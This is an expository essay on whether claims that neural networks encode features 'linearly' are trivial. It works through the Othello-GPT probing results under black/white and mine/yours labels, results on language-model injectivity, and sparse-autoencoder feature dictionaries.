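# The triviality objection to claims that a network encodes something linearly

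## What a linear encoding is, and how Othello-GPT's board became linear when the labels changed

Researchers in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks, often report that a trained network encodes some fact about its input *linearly*, meaning that a weighted sum of the numbers inside the network gives the fact. Many of these reports hold only when the researchers describe the fact in the right variables. The triviality objection is that if researchers can choose the variables freely, they can make any recoverable fact linearly encoded, so the word "linearly" adds nothing.

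A small network trained on the board game Othello shows why the worry is reasonable. In 2022, one group of researchers tried to read the colours of the discs from the network with weighted sums and largely failed. In 2023, another group used the same network, with its weights unchanged, but labelled each disc "mine" or "yours" instead of "black" or "white", and succeeded almost perfectly.

### Activations, targets and probes

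A neural network processes its input in layers, and at each layer it produces a list of numbers called the activation vector, written h. In Othello-GPT, h has 512 entries. The target, written z, is the property of the input or of the world that a researcher wants to read from h, such as the content of a square on a board, the sentiment of a film review, or the latitude of a city. A nuisance variable is anything else that changes the activations, such as how long the game has lasted.

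A probe is a second, much smaller model that predicts the target z from the activation vector h. The researcher runs the network on many inputs, records each activation vector with the target's true value, fits the probe to most of these pairs and tests it on the rest. The network's weights stay fixed. A target is decodable if some function of the activations recovers it, however complicated.

A linear probe computes only weighted sums of the entries of h plus a constant, written Wh + b in matrix notation. When the target is a category, the probe computes one such sum per category and picks the category with the largest sum. Each activation vector is a point in a 512-dimensional space, which a linear probe divides with flat boundaries. A nonlinear probe can use boundaries that bend, usually by multiplying h by a matrix, setting negative entries to zero, and multiplying the result by a second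 matrix.

Researchers prefer linear probes partly because a flexible enough probe may compute the target itself from other information in the activations, in which case a high score reflects the probe's computation rather than the network's. Another reason is that the network's next layer typically begins by taking weighted sums of the current activations, so a target that a weighted sum can recover is available to that layer in a single step.

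Such results led to the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. Its strong form covers all the features a network uses, and its weak form only some of them. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, counted 612 papers using the term by December 2025, 447 of them from that year. They also listed several counterexamples to the strong form, including days of the week, which some language models arrange in a circle. They argue that a claim of linearity is well defined only relative to a particular model, a place in that model, a dataset and a definition of the feature. The trouble with Othello lies in the definition of the feature.

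### Decoding and encoding

"The network encodes z linearly" can mean two things, which people often conflate. In the decoding form, z is a linear function of the activations h, so z = Wh + b for some W and b. In the encoding form, h is a linear function of z's coordinates. Each feature has its own direction, and h is the sum of those directions, each multiplied by the value of its feature.

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, made the distinction precise. They write the encoding form, which they call linear representation, as f = Az. Here f is the activation vector, z the list of all m feature values, and the columns of A are the features' directions. The decoding form, linear accessibility, demands for each feature i a probe vector bᵢ whose inner product with the activations comes within some error ε of the feature's value:

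|⟨bᵢ, f⟩ − zᵢ| < ε

The encoding form can hold while the decoding form fails. Suppose a toy network has three on/off features, z₁, z₂ and z₃, at most one of which is on at a time, and its only activation is the number z₁ + 2z₂ + 3z₃. This representation is perfectly linear, and a lookup table can recover every feature from it. But no weighted sum with a threshold can detect the second feature, because it produces an activation of 2, which lies between the 1 and 3 that the other two features produce. The decoding form can also hold while the encoding form fails. If the activations are the pair (z, z²), a linear probe can recover z from the first entry, but the pair as a whole is not a linear function of z.

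Garg and colleagues also compare how many neurons linear and nonlinear decoding need. Suppose that at most k of the m features are active at once. With nonlinear decoding, a number of neurons of order k log(m/k) is enough to store all m features. Linear decoding needs a number of order at least (k²/log k) · log(m/k), and order k² log m suffices. The number of neurons therefore grows roughly with the square of k under linear decoding, rather than with k itself. Once the list of features is fixed, linear accessibility is a stronger condition than linear representation, and a network can fail it, so this part of a linearity claim does not look trivial. The triviality objection applies to the earlier step of choosing which features to list.

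Probe scores are evidence about the decoding form. Experiments that add a vector to the activations and measure the change in output come closer to testing the encoding form, but only along the directions of the added vectors. The Othello papers contain both kinds of evidence.

### The board in black and white

Othello is a two-player game on an eight-by-eight board. It starts with four discs in the centre, and black moves first. A player places a disc so that one or more of the opponent's discs are trapped in a straight line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs flip to the player's colour. A disc can therefore change colour many times in a game.

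Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer GPT to continue transcripts of Othello games, which list the squares played in order. The network received no board, rules or colours, and its vocabulary was 60 tokens, one for each square on which a player can move. They trained one version on 20 million synthetic games of random legal moves and another on about 112,000 championship games. On games it had not seen, the synthetic version's top prediction was an illegal move 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93.29 per cent for an untrained network. To check for memorization, they chose one of the four possible opening moves, removed every game that began with it from the training data, and trained again. The error rate on test games was 0.02 per cent.

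Legality in Othello depends on the colours of the discs, so a network this good at predicting legal moves might well represent the board in its activations. Li and colleagues trained probes to label each square as black, white or empty. On the synthetic version, linear probes had error rates of 20.4 to 23.1 per cent, depending on the layer. The same probes had error rates of 26.7 to 28.9 per cent on a network with random weights, so training the network had lowered the error by only a few points. Nonlinear probes had error rates between 11.3 per cent at the first layer and 1.7 per cent at the seventh on the trained network, and about 26 per cent on the random one.

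They then tested whether the network used the information the nonlinear probe had found. Starting at a chosen layer, they adjusted the activations by gradient descent until the probe's output was a board with one square changed, then let the network compute its prediction. They compared its most probable moves with the legal moves on the altered board, counting illegal moves included and legal moves omitted as errors. Across 1,000 positions reachable in legal play, the network averaged 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 without the adjustment. Across 1,000 positions unreachable in legal play, it averaged 0.06 errors, compared with 2.59.

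So Othello-GPT represented the board, and this representation affected its output. Li and colleagues concluded that the representation appeared to be "nonlinear in an essential way," which was a fair reading of their results given the labels they had used.

### The same weights with different labels

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) downloaded the synthetic version's weights and changed only the three labels, to mine, yours and empty. "Mine" means the colour of the player whose turn it is, so they counted black discs as mine at odd time steps and white discs as mine at even ones. With these labels, a linear probe was more than 99 per cent accurate in the middle layers. In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023) trained an eight-layer model on the same kind of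 synthetic games and found nearly the same accuracies. The table gives accuracies in per cent; those for 2022 are 100 minus the published error rates.

| Depth | Linear, black/white/empty (Li and colleagues) | Nonlinear, black/white/empty (Li and colleagues) | Linear, black/white/empty (Nanda and colleagues) | Linear, mine/yours/empty (Nanda and colleagues) | Linear, black/white/empty (Hazineh and colleagues) | Linear, mine/yours/empty (Hazineh and colleagues) |
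|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78.1 | 88.7 | 62.2 | 90.9 | 75.7 | 90.8 |
| 2 | 79.5 | 92.5 | 74.8 | 94.8 | 75.8 | 94.8 |
| 3 | 79.6 | 95.2 | 74.9 | 97.2 | 75.7 | 97.1 |
| 4 | 79.4 | 96.6 | 75.0 | 98.3 | 75.7 | 98.3 |
| 5 | 78.9 | 97.6 | 75.0 | 99 | 75.6 | 99.1 |
| 6 | 78.4 | 98.2 | 74.9 | 99.4 | 75.4 | 99.5 |
| 7 | 77.8 | 98.3 | 74.8 | 99.6 | 74.9 | 99.5 |
| 8 | 76.9 | 95.4 | 74.4 | 99.5 | 74.9 | 99.5 |

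The rows are the eight depths at which each paper took its readings, and the depths may not match exactly between papers. The odd 62.2 in the first row probably comes from before the first layer, where the activations at each position reflect only the latest move and its place in the sequence. The 90.9 beside it is very unlikely to come from there. The comparison still holds, because none of the linear black/white columns reaches 80 and both mine/yours columns start above 90. In the later layers, the linear probe with the new labels beats the nonlinear probe with the old ones.

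Steering the model also became simpler. For each square, the linear probe has one list of weights for "mine", one for "yours" and one for "empty", and each list is a direction in activation space. To turn a disc from yours to mine, Nanda and colleagues added a multiple of that square's "mine" direction to the activations at every layer. The model's predictions then averaged 0.10 errors when compared with the legal moves on the altered board, against 2.723 with no intervention and 0.12 with the earlier gradient method. When they instead erased a disc by adding the "empty" direction, the average was 0.02, against 2.73 and 0.11. The probe's directions therefore worked for changing the model's board state as well as for reading it. This was not guaranteed, since Garg and colleagues proved that a feature's probe vector can differ considerably from its representation vector.

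The same paper found that a linear probe could detect which discs the latest move had flipped, and that subtracting that direction also shifted the predictions, though less cleanly (0.486 errors against 1.686). From about the thirtieth move, the network's legal moves were often complete at an earlier layer than its board, so the network cannot rely only on the board to predict moves. The probes also lost some accuracy late in the game, although steering still worked.

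Hazineh and colleagues edited one layer at a time and measured how closely the network's output then resembled its output for the board they had imposed. The edits worked mostly in the middle layers and early in the game. They had no visible effect in the last two layers, although linear probes were close to their most accurate there. In a network with a single layer, the new labels could be linearly decoded with about 90 per cent accuracy, but editing the board did not change the network's moves. So even with the "right" labels, high linear decodability does not show that the network uses the encoding.

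### Why one labelling is straight and the other is not

The relabelling leaves the empty squares alone. For an occupied square, two bits tell the whole story. Let m be 1 if the disc belongs to the player about to move and 0 if it belongs to the opponent, and let t be 1 if black is about to move and 0 if white is. The colour of the disc follows from the two. Suppose that the activations carry m along one axis and t along another, so that the four combinations sit at the corners of a square:

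| | yours (m = 0) | mine (m = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| black to move (t = 1) | white disc | black disc |
| white to move (t = 0) | black disc | white disc |

A vertical line down the middle puts both "mine" corners on the right and both "yours" corners on the left. No line separates black from white, because each colour occupies two opposite corners. To see why, suppose a linear rule gives each corner (m, t) the score αm + βt + c and classifies the disc as black if the score is positive. The scores of the two black corners, (1, 1) and (0, 0), add up to α + β + 2c, and so do the scores of the two white corners, (1, 0) and (0, 1). If both black scores were positive and both white scores negative, this sum would have to be both positive and negative.

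This is the pattern of XOR, written ⊕, the operation on two bits that gives 1 when they differ and 0 when they agree. With b = 1 for a black disc, b ⊕ t is 1 exactly when the disc's colour is not that of the player to move, so b ⊕ t marks the discs that are yours, and mine is its opposite:

m = 1 ⊕ b ⊕ t

The extra 1 only swaps the names of the two classes, which doesn't affect whether a line can separate them. Solving for the colour gives b = 1 ⊕ m ⊕ t, which has the same form, so neither variable is logically more basic than the other. If the axes of the square had been b and t, a line would have separated black from white, and mine and yours would each have occupied a pair of diagonally opposite corners.

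The XOR square also accounts for the size of the failure. Li and colleagues report that a probe which always answers "empty" is right 52.95 per cent of the time, so about 47 per cent of the cases are occupied squares. Occupancy is easy to read linearly, because a square fills when its move appears in the transcript and never empties again. A probe that gets occupancy right but guesses the colour at random should score about 76.5 per cent, which is 52.95 plus half of the remaining 47. Apart from one outlier of 62.2, the linear black/white scores in the table run from 74.4 to 79.6. A probe trained in the usual way on a balanced XOR square does end up guessing at random, because the black and white corners have the same average position and no weighting of the two axes improves its predicted probabilities. This rough estimate suggests that the black/white probes were detecting which squares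 held discs and very little about the discs' colour.

A network with m and t on two axes could also make black and white linear by devoting a third axis to b. The four combinations would then form the corners of a tetrahedron instead of lying in one plane, and a flat cut can separate those corners into any two groups. With 512 dimensions, the network apparently has room for a third axis. The low black/white scores are therefore evidence about this particular network, whose activations seem to have no strong direction for a disc's absolute colour.

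When black is to move, "mine" and "black" refer to the same discs, so the mine/yours probe reads colours without any change; when white is to move, it reads them with the two names swapped. The only nonlinearity the nonlinear probe had to supply is this conditional swap, which depends on whose turn it is, one bit shared by every square on the board. Translating "black" into "mine" therefore requires knowing the turn as well as the disc's colour. Because the new label combines these two variables, adopting it is a larger liberty than switching from metres to feet.

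### What later work confirmed and qualified

Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) reproduced the 99 per cent accuracy in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, again using linear probes trained with player-relative labels. Two of the three also wrote the 2023 paper, so their result is a less independent check than the agreement with Hazineh's group. Other researchers have adopted the new labels. *How GPT learns layer by layer* (2025), for example, fits its linear probes to "own", "enemy" and "empty". This shows that the relabelling has become established practice, but it isn't independent evidence that it was right.

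In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models of different designs, from GPT-2 to Qwen2.5, on Othello. They found that all seven learned the layout of the board, with up to 99 per cent accuracy in a test that uses no labelled boards. This makes it less likely that the board in the activations is peculiar to one small network, but it does not show which labels make it linear.

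Pranjal Garg (not the Garg of the theorem above) argues in *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) that a probe score means little until one knows how well simple features of the input predict the same target. For Othello, the simple features record which player placed each disc but not whether it was later flipped. On black/white/empty labels, a predictor using only these features reached 0.80 accuracy, while the linear probe on the network's activations reached 0.74. On mine/theirs/empty labels, the simple features reached 0.81 and the linear probe 0.99, which by Garg's calculation is 92 per cent of the possible improvement.

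These numbers are evidence against one deflationary reading of the 2023 result, that the new labels were just easier to predict. The two labellings are about equally hard to predict from the simple features (0.80 and 0.81). They differ greatly only when a linear probe is applied to the network. With the new labels, the information the probe extracts includes the effect of captures, which is the part of the board that takes some computation to work out.

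An ordinary linear probe for the board learns 192 separate directions, three for each of 64 squares, with no stated relation among them. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg trained a probe that builds every direction from shared parts: a vector r_s for each square, a vector f_c for each of the labels mine, yours and empty, and a single linear map from the activations to a small matrix B. The score for label c on square s is r_sᵀ B f_c. This probe also reached 99 per cent, with 57.5 per cent of the ordinary probe's parameters, and they could recover the ordinary probe's directions from its weights. Once training has fixed r_s and f_c, the score is still a weighted sum of activations, so the board is still linearly encoded. But the result suggests that the 192 directions share a structure that the ordinary probe doesn't show, so the first linear description that works need not be the most informative.

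### Linear all along?

Several findings support the view that Othello-GPT's board was linear all along and that the first paper used the wrong labels. The weights were the same in both studies, so whatever made the second probe succeed was already present when the first one failed. Adding a single vector changed the predicted moves as the new labels implied. Other evidence does not depend on a probe. Nanda and colleagues and Hazineh and colleagues both found attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier moves to the current one, that attend only to every second move, some to the current player's moves and some to the opponent's. Nobody had trained these heads on mine/yours labels. In hindsight, the labels also suit the task, because the rule for a legal move is the same for both players when stated in terms of one's own discs and the opponent's.

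But the labels that a human observer would write down first had failed, and the successful ones came afterwards, from people who were looking for a description that would work. Nanda and colleagues themselves warned against projecting human preconceptions onto a network, and illustrated the difficulty with Newton's law of gravitation. If a network computes the force between two bodies and one of its neurons holds the square of their distance, that neuron could be described as a nonlinear representation of distance or as a linear representation of squared distance, which is the quantity in Newton's formula. They answered that "what constitutes a natural feature may be in the eye of the beholder."

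The claim that the board is nonlinear in black and white is still true, but researchers now use a different description of "the board". If the network had instead put colour on one axis and turn on the other, black and white would have worked at the first attempt, and the literature would very likely have reported, in the same words, that Othello-GPT encodes the board linearly. The same sentence would then have described two quite different networks, each under the labels that happened to suit it. This leaves open whether the encoding was linear all along or researchers kept changing the labels until a straight line fitted.

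## The objection, premise by premise, and where it holds

The two descriptions of Othello-GPT's board suggest a general argument against linearity claims. No paper appears to set it out in full, although several come close to parts of it. It has three premises:

1. Recoding a target loses no information. A recoding φ is invertible, so anyone who knows φ(z) can work out z, and anyone who knows z can work out φ(z).
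2. Every decodable target has a recoding in which it is linear. If some function recovers z from the activations h, then there are a φ, a matrix W and a vector b such that φ(z) = Wh + b.
3. A claim that is true of every decodable target adds nothing to the claim that the target is decodable.

If premise 2 is true, "z is linear in some parameterization" is only a longer way of writing "z is decodable", because the two phrases apply to exactly the same targets. The converse of premise 2 is easy to show. If φ(z) = Wh + b, one can recover z by computing Wh + b and then undoing φ.

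Premise 2 is a mathematical statement, and its truth turns out to depend on how much of the input the target describes.

### Complete states

Suppose first that the target is a complete state s, one that determines the activation vector h. For Othello-GPT, s could be the transcript of the game so far, and for a chatbot, the whole text in its context window. Then h = e(s), where e is the function the network computes from its input to the layer in question. Suppose also that e is injective, meaning that different states always give different activation vectors. This is equivalent to s being decodable from h, because no function can recover s from h if two states share the same h.

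Now choose φ = e. This is a legitimate recoding. It turns each state into a list of numbers, and since e is injective, one can turn the list back into the state. Let W be the identity matrix, which leaves every vector as it is, and let b be zero. Then

φ(s) = e(s) = h = Wh + b

and the state is exactly linear in the activations. Premise 2 therefore holds for every complete state, and the proof uses no fact about the network except injectivity.

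For Othello-GPT, the recoding would define 512 new variables, where the first is the value of the first activation on the transcript, the second is the value of the second activation, and so on. Together these variables determine the transcript, and in terms of them the network encodes the whole history of the game linearly and without error. This is obviously a cheat, since the new variables are the activations under another name, but it still counts as a recoding because it preserves the information, which is all a recoding has to do.

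### Do real language models keep their inputs apart?

The proof would matter little if real networks often gave different inputs the same activations. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2026) proves that this essentially never happens for a broad class of models, even though some of their components merge different values. Normalization, for example, largely removes differences in overall scale.

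Their theorem covers decoder-only transformers, the design behind GPT-style models, with a finite vocabulary and a finite context window. Every component must be real-analytic, meaning that a convergent power series describes it near any point. The common activation functions GELU and tanh qualify. The initial weights must be drawn from a distribution with a density, such as a Gaussian, and training must consist of a finite number of gradient-descent steps with step sizes between 0 and 1. Then, with probability one, any two different prompts give different activation vectors at the last token.

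For any two fixed prompts, the squared distance between their activation vectors is also a real-analytic function of the weights, so it is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set of weights that has no volume. Nikolaou and colleagues rule out the first possibility by constructing weights that separate the two prompts. Randomly drawn weights therefore avoid a collision with probability one. This remains true after any finite number of training steps, because their distribution still has a density. Outside a negligible set of weights, a gradient step can stretch or bend a region of weight space but cannot flatten it to zero volume. Since there are only finitely many prompts, the result holds for all pairs at once.

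Nikolaou and colleagues also searched for collisions among 100,000 prompts, which took about five billion comparisons, and found none. In Llama-3.1-8B, the two closest prompts were 0.001 apart at the first layer and 0.620 apart at the last. The threshold for a collision was one millionth.

The theorem does not cover non-smooth components or models that round their numbers to a few allowed values. Rounding the weights seems to do little harm. The 2025 version of *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* reports no collisions in several models with 4-bit or 8-bit weights. Rounding the activations is riskier because it can merge nearby vectors directly. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) reports no collisions with 8-bit activations but a modest number with 4-bit activations, mostly in deeper layers.

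So the assumption behind the identity recoding is realistic. It holds before training as well as after, which means that even a language model with random weights "linearly encodes" every prompt in some parameterization.

Injectivity also makes decodability a very weak property. If h determines the prompt, every property of the prompt can be decoded from h, so a linearity claim that amounted only to decodability would have almost no content. Li and colleagues' nonlinear probes nevertheless did badly on an Othello network with random weights. If that network meets the theorem's assumptions, some function recovers the board from its activations, but probes of limited size with limited data did not find it. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) uses injectivity similarly to prove that unrestricted alignment maps can match any network to any algorithm under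 fairly weak assumptions.

### One feature for every state

The identity recoding applies to the decoding form of the claim, in which z is a linear function of h. The encoding form, in which h is a linear function of the features, is even easier to satisfy.

Suppose there are finitely many states, s₁ to sₙ. Give each state its own one-hot feature, which is 1 in that state and 0 in all others, and let z be the vector of these features. Let A be the matrix whose i-th column is the activation vector for sᵢ. In state sᵢ only the i-th feature is on, so Az is the i-th column of A, which is the activation vector for that state. The activations are therefore a linear function of the features.

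This works for any function from states to activations, including a table of random numbers. It even works for a network that gives every state the same activation vector. All the columns of A are then equal, and nobody could decode anything from the activations. So if the features can be chosen freely, a claim in the encoding form does not imply decodability. Garg and colleagues' theorems about how many features a network can store avoid this problem because they take the list of features as given.

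Researchers who use sparse autoencoders have run into the same problem in practice. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to represent each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. In *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, Smith (2024) credits Leo Gao with the observation that the limit of ever larger dictionaries is uninteresting, because the autoencoder could learn one direction for each data point. Smith's own example is a model that represents coloured shapes, with three colours and three shapes. Six features are enough, one for each colour and each shape, but a larger dictionary could instead have a direction for each of the nine combinations. Both descriptions would be linear, but the second wouldn't show that a red circle and a red square share a colour.

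Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, show what it takes to rule such descriptions out. They require that at most K features are active on any input, that each feature's direction has length one, and that

‖Av‖ ≥ γ‖v‖

for some fixed γ > 0 and every list v with at most 2K non-zero entries. The inequality restores decodability. If two lists of feature values, each with at most K non-zero entries, gave the same activations, then A would send their difference to zero, and by the inequality the difference would itself be zero.

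They then prove that if the inputs cover the combinations of features richly enough, no other dictionary of this kind can describe the same activations exactly with fewer features per input. A dictionary with fewer features in total must use at least twice as many on some input. One-hot coordinates use a single feature per input, so the theorem excludes them whenever K is at least 2. A finite one-hot dictionary would put every activation vector on one of finitely many lines through the origin, which the richness assumption rules out.

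Strictly, though, the richness assumption requires infinitely many inputs when K is at least 2, because any finite set of points lies on finitely many lines. A language model with a finite vocabulary and context window has finitely many possible prompts, so the theorem is an idealization for such a model. In practice, the obstacle to one-hot coordinates is the enormous dictionary they would need.

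Peng and colleagues also have evidence that learned features are not arbitrary. They trained sparse autoencoders with between 512 and 131,072 features on two embedding models. In dictionaries of roughly 4,000 features, about 70 per cent of the features had a match in all five larger sizes. Between dictionaries trained on different kinds of text, 26 to 59 per cent of features matched, compared with at most 15 per cent for principal component analysis, a standard method that finds the directions of greatest variation. Features invented for individual data points would not be expected to recur like this. The matches show that the encoding form can have testable consequences once the features have to be few and sparse, though they don't prove that the activations have one true set of features.

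### Targets that leave something out

Most linearity claims are about a target z that captures only part of the input, such as the colour of a disc or the sentiment of a review. Many inputs share the same value of z but differ in nuisance variables, so their activation vectors differ too. This rules out the identity recoding, because φ must assign one code to each value of z, and each value has many activation vectors.

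There is an exact condition for when some recoding works. A suitable φ exists if and only if there is an affine projection of the activations, L(h) = Wh + b, with two properties:

- inputs with the same value of z have the same L(h);
- inputs with different values of z have different L(h).

To prove this, suppose first that φ(z) = Wh + b for some invertible φ, and let L(h) be the right-hand side. Equal values of z have equal codes, and different values have different codes because φ is invertible, so L has both properties. Conversely, suppose that L has both properties. For each value v, define φ(v) as the L(h) of any input for which z = v. All such inputs give the same L(h), so the choice of input does not matter. Different values give different results, so φ is invertible.

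The first property always holds for a complete state, because the state fixes h. It is very hard to satisfy for a partial target, because L has to cancel the effect of every nuisance variable. Let D be the space spanned by the differences between activation vectors for inputs that share a value of z. W must send all of D to zero. A recoding therefore exists exactly when D contains no difference between activation vectors for inputs with *different* values of z, since one can then choose a W that sends only the vectors in D to zero.

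For some targets, every recoding fails. Suppose a network has two activations, the distance of a trip in kilometres and its duration in minutes, and the target is the average speed, which can be decoded by dividing distance by duration. Two trips at one kilometre per minute could have the activations (1, 1) and (2, 2), which differ by (1, 1). Two trips at two kilometres per minute could have (2, 1) and (4, 2), which differ by (2, 1). These two differences span the plane, so D is the whole plane. Squaring the speed, taking its logarithm or replacing it with an arbitrary code still doesn't make it a weighted sum of distance and duration, so premise 2 is false for this target.

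Something similar probably happens in large networks. In Othello-GPT, very many transcripts leave a given square "mine". If 513 of them have activation vectors in general position, their differences span all 512 dimensions, and no recoding makes the square's state exactly linear. This is compatible with the probe's near-perfect accuracy, because a probe that picks the largest score only requires the activations to fall on the correct side of a boundary, while an exact equation requires them to give an exact value.

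Researchers therefore settle for approximate linearity, and a free choice of φ helps less than one might expect. For a given W, the best recoding in terms of squared error sends each value of z to the average of Wh + b over the inputs with that value. What remains is the spread around these averages, which comes from the nuisance variables, and no φ can reduce it. (The spread has to be small relative to the gaps between the averages, because multiplying W by 0.001 shrinks both.)

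Very small samples are the exception. With at most 513 inputs in general position, one can solve Wh + b = z exactly for any numerical target, even random numbers, without recoding. Testing the probe on held-out inputs guards against this. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) describes a related problem in comparing two networks. If each network has at least as many activations as there are sampled inputs, and the activation vectors are linearly independent, a similarity measure that ignores all invertible linear transformations cannot distinguish the two networks.

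### Bits, class names and XOR

When the target is a single bit, φ has almost no freedom. As a label, a bit can only stay as it is or flip. If φ replaces the labels with numbers or vectors, say p for 0 and q for 1, then

φ(z) = p + (q − p)z

which is already a linear function of z. So φ(z) is linear in the activations exactly when z is, and recoding never helps. This takes in a large share of the targets that researchers probe for, such as whether a statement is true or a review is positive.

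XOR shows that a bit can be decodable and still have no linear recoding. Suppose the activations carry two bits, a and c, along two independent directions and carry nothing else, and let the target be x = a ⊕ c. This is the Othello square again, where no weighted sum could separate the two pairs of opposite corners, so x is not linear. Since recoding never helps a single bit, no φ exists, although a table with four entries would decode x perfectly. (A third activation for the product ac would remove the obstacle, because a ⊕ c = a + c − 2ac.)

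The result also depends on what it means for a and c to be linear. With both bits exactly on their own axes, "a and c" and "a or c" are easy to detect, because the first holds when a + c exceeds 1.5 and the second when it exceeds 0.5. But *linear* often means only that a flat boundary separates the inputs with the feature from those without it. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024) points out that under this looser meaning neither combination has to be linear, even if the directions for reading the two features are perpendicular. The paper therefore adopts a stricter definition, which limits the interference between features to some ε. Two neurons that read off the features are then enough to make both combinations linear in the activations of the next layer.

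Targets with several categories allow more relabellings, but these do not help an ordinary linear probe either. After the classes are renamed, each class's weights and constant can be moved to its new name. The same weighted sum is still the largest on each input, so the accuracy does not change. For example, the best linear probe is equally accurate under all six ways of shuffling the names "black", "white" and "empty". The 2023 improvement on Othello-GPT therefore came from making the labels depend on whose turn it was, not from renaming the contents of a square.

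Recoding has more effect when the claim is about numerical coordinates. If a language model arranges the days of the week in a circle, the number of the day, from 1 to 7, is not a weighted sum of the model's activations. But we can recode each day as a point on a circle, with coordinates (cos θ, sin θ). If a projection of the activations recovers these coordinates and cancels everything else, the day is linear under the new coding and is no longer a counterexample to the strong linear representation hypothesis.

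*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) offers another way to redescribe such circles. Its experiments show that the ring of months can emerge when a network compresses and reconstructs features that each have a single direction. On that description, the months are separate linear features whose directions form a ring. The paper also allows that some features may instead carry trigonometric values along linear directions. It suggests that this could conflict with a stricter meaning of linearity, in which doubling a feature doubles its representation. So researchers can agree about where the activations lie and still disagree about whether the months are encoded linearly, because they have chosen different variables.

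### Recoding several variables at once

In the XOR example, recoding the target x jointly with the bit c removes the obstacle. The recoding replaces the pair (x, c) with (x ⊕ c, c). Since x = a ⊕ c, the new pair is (a, c), and both a and c are linear in the activations. The recoding loses no information, because applying it again gives back the original pair.

The same argument works in general. We can add nuisance variables to any target until together they specify a complete state. If the network has different activations for different states, the identity recoding applies, and the whole collection is linear in some parameterization. In the speed example, adding duration is enough, because (speed, duration) determines (distance, duration) and vice versa. Premise 2 is therefore true for any target, provided the recoding may mix the target with enough other variables.

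But premise 1 is now true only of the collection. A joint recoding preserves all the information in the pair (x, c), but the new variable a is not a version of x. If c is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the value of x, then a on its own carries no information about x. Someone who learns that an Othello disc is "mine", but not whose turn it is, cannot name its colour. The claim that the network encodes a linearly is therefore about a different variable, not the same claim about x in a better notation.

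The objection holds when the target is a complete state, or when the researcher allows joint recodings and makes the claim about the whole collection of variables. For a partial target recoded by itself, premise 2 is false in general, and "linear in some parameterization" is a stronger claim than "decodable".

### Naming the parameterization

Premise 3 looks harder to fault, because if every complete state is linear in some parameterization, saying so of a particular state adds nothing. But researchers rarely claim only that. They name a parameterization, as Nanda and colleagues did with mine, yours and empty, and linearity in a named parameterization doesn't follow from decodability. A network that encoded only absolute colour on one axis and the turn on another would contain the same information but fail the mine/yours test.

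In curve fitting, for comparison, it is trivial to say that ten points with different horizontal positions lie on a smooth curve, because some smooth curve passes through any such set. Saying that they lie on a parabola is not trivial, but it is much less impressive if whoever says it tried one kind of curve after another and would have accepted any that fitted.

The objection therefore applies more strongly to a named parameterization the more alternatives the researcher would have accepted. If any recoding of a complete state is allowed, the search cannot fail, so its success is no evidence about the network. When a single bit is recoded by itself, there are no alternatives to search through, so a linear probe's success is evidence that the network encodes the bit linearly. The Othello result lies between these cases because the new labels mix the square with one other bit, and nobody has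 said how many other mixtures would have been acceptable.

Yao and colleagues make a parallel point about transforming the activations rather than the target. They require a claim about a representation to stay true under a stated group of transformations. One can always meet this requirement by choosing a smaller group or weakening the claim, so meeting it is uninformative by itself. They measure a claim's strength by the largest group under which it stays true.

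### Redefining features after the fact

The most similar published objection concerns the linear representation hypothesis as a whole. Smith, who distinguished its weak and strong versions, considered the weak version well supported and the strong one much more speculative. He warned that a long list of linear features is not necessarily good evidence that the remaining features are linear too.

Lee and colleagues adopt this distinction in their survey and argue that the weak version is harder to test. It is a claim about only *some* features, so finding a nonlinear feature does not contradict it. Defenders of the hypothesis can always reply that the feature was never one of those they meant. Lee and colleagues call this "post hoc redefinition of features".

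This escape takes the failed feature off the list, whereas recoding keeps the feature and describes it in other variables. The difference matters for the strong version of the hypothesis, which is supposed to be easy to refute because it doesn't allow features to be taken off the list. If features can be recoded freely, the strong version is also hard to refute, at least for targets like the days of the week, where a suitable recoding exists. Its testability therefore depends on how strict the rules for describing features are.

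As a remedy, Lee and colleagues propose that each claim should concern one specific feature, and their Definition 4 turns this into a formula. Besides the model, the location in it and a distribution D of inputs, the claim must specify the feature, by giving its set of possible values, a function y(x) that assigns a value to each input x, a loss ℓ that scores predictions, and a tolerance ε. The feature is linearly represented if there are a W and a b for which the average loss is within the tolerance:

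E_{x∼D} [ ℓ(W h(x) + b, y(x)) ] ≤ ε

Here h(x) is the activation vector at the chosen location. For a categorical feature, the loss can be 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, which makes the left-hand side the probe's error rate. A claim that the model uses the representation must meet a separate condition, which is that a specified intervention on h changes the output in the way that a change in the feature would.

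With a tolerance of, say, 5 per cent, the definition makes the claim about the middle layers of Othello-GPT false when the values of y are black, white and empty, and true when they are mine, yours and empty. The two results are consistent because they concern different functions y. Changing the labels produces a new claim with its own test, so Lee and colleagues' proposal does prevent people from saving a failed claim by relabelling, which is what they complain about.

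Fixing the feature in the definition may not answer the triviality objection, because it only means stating the feature. A researcher can try a hundred labellings and then precisely specify the one that works. Also requiring researchers to choose the feature before seeing the results would help. The mine/yours labels partly meet this requirement, because they worked on the network Li and colleagues trained and also on the separate network of Hazineh and colleagues. The identity recoding would probably do worse on a second network, because one network's activations are not in general weighted sums of another's, although two networks trained on the same data may be somewhat similar.

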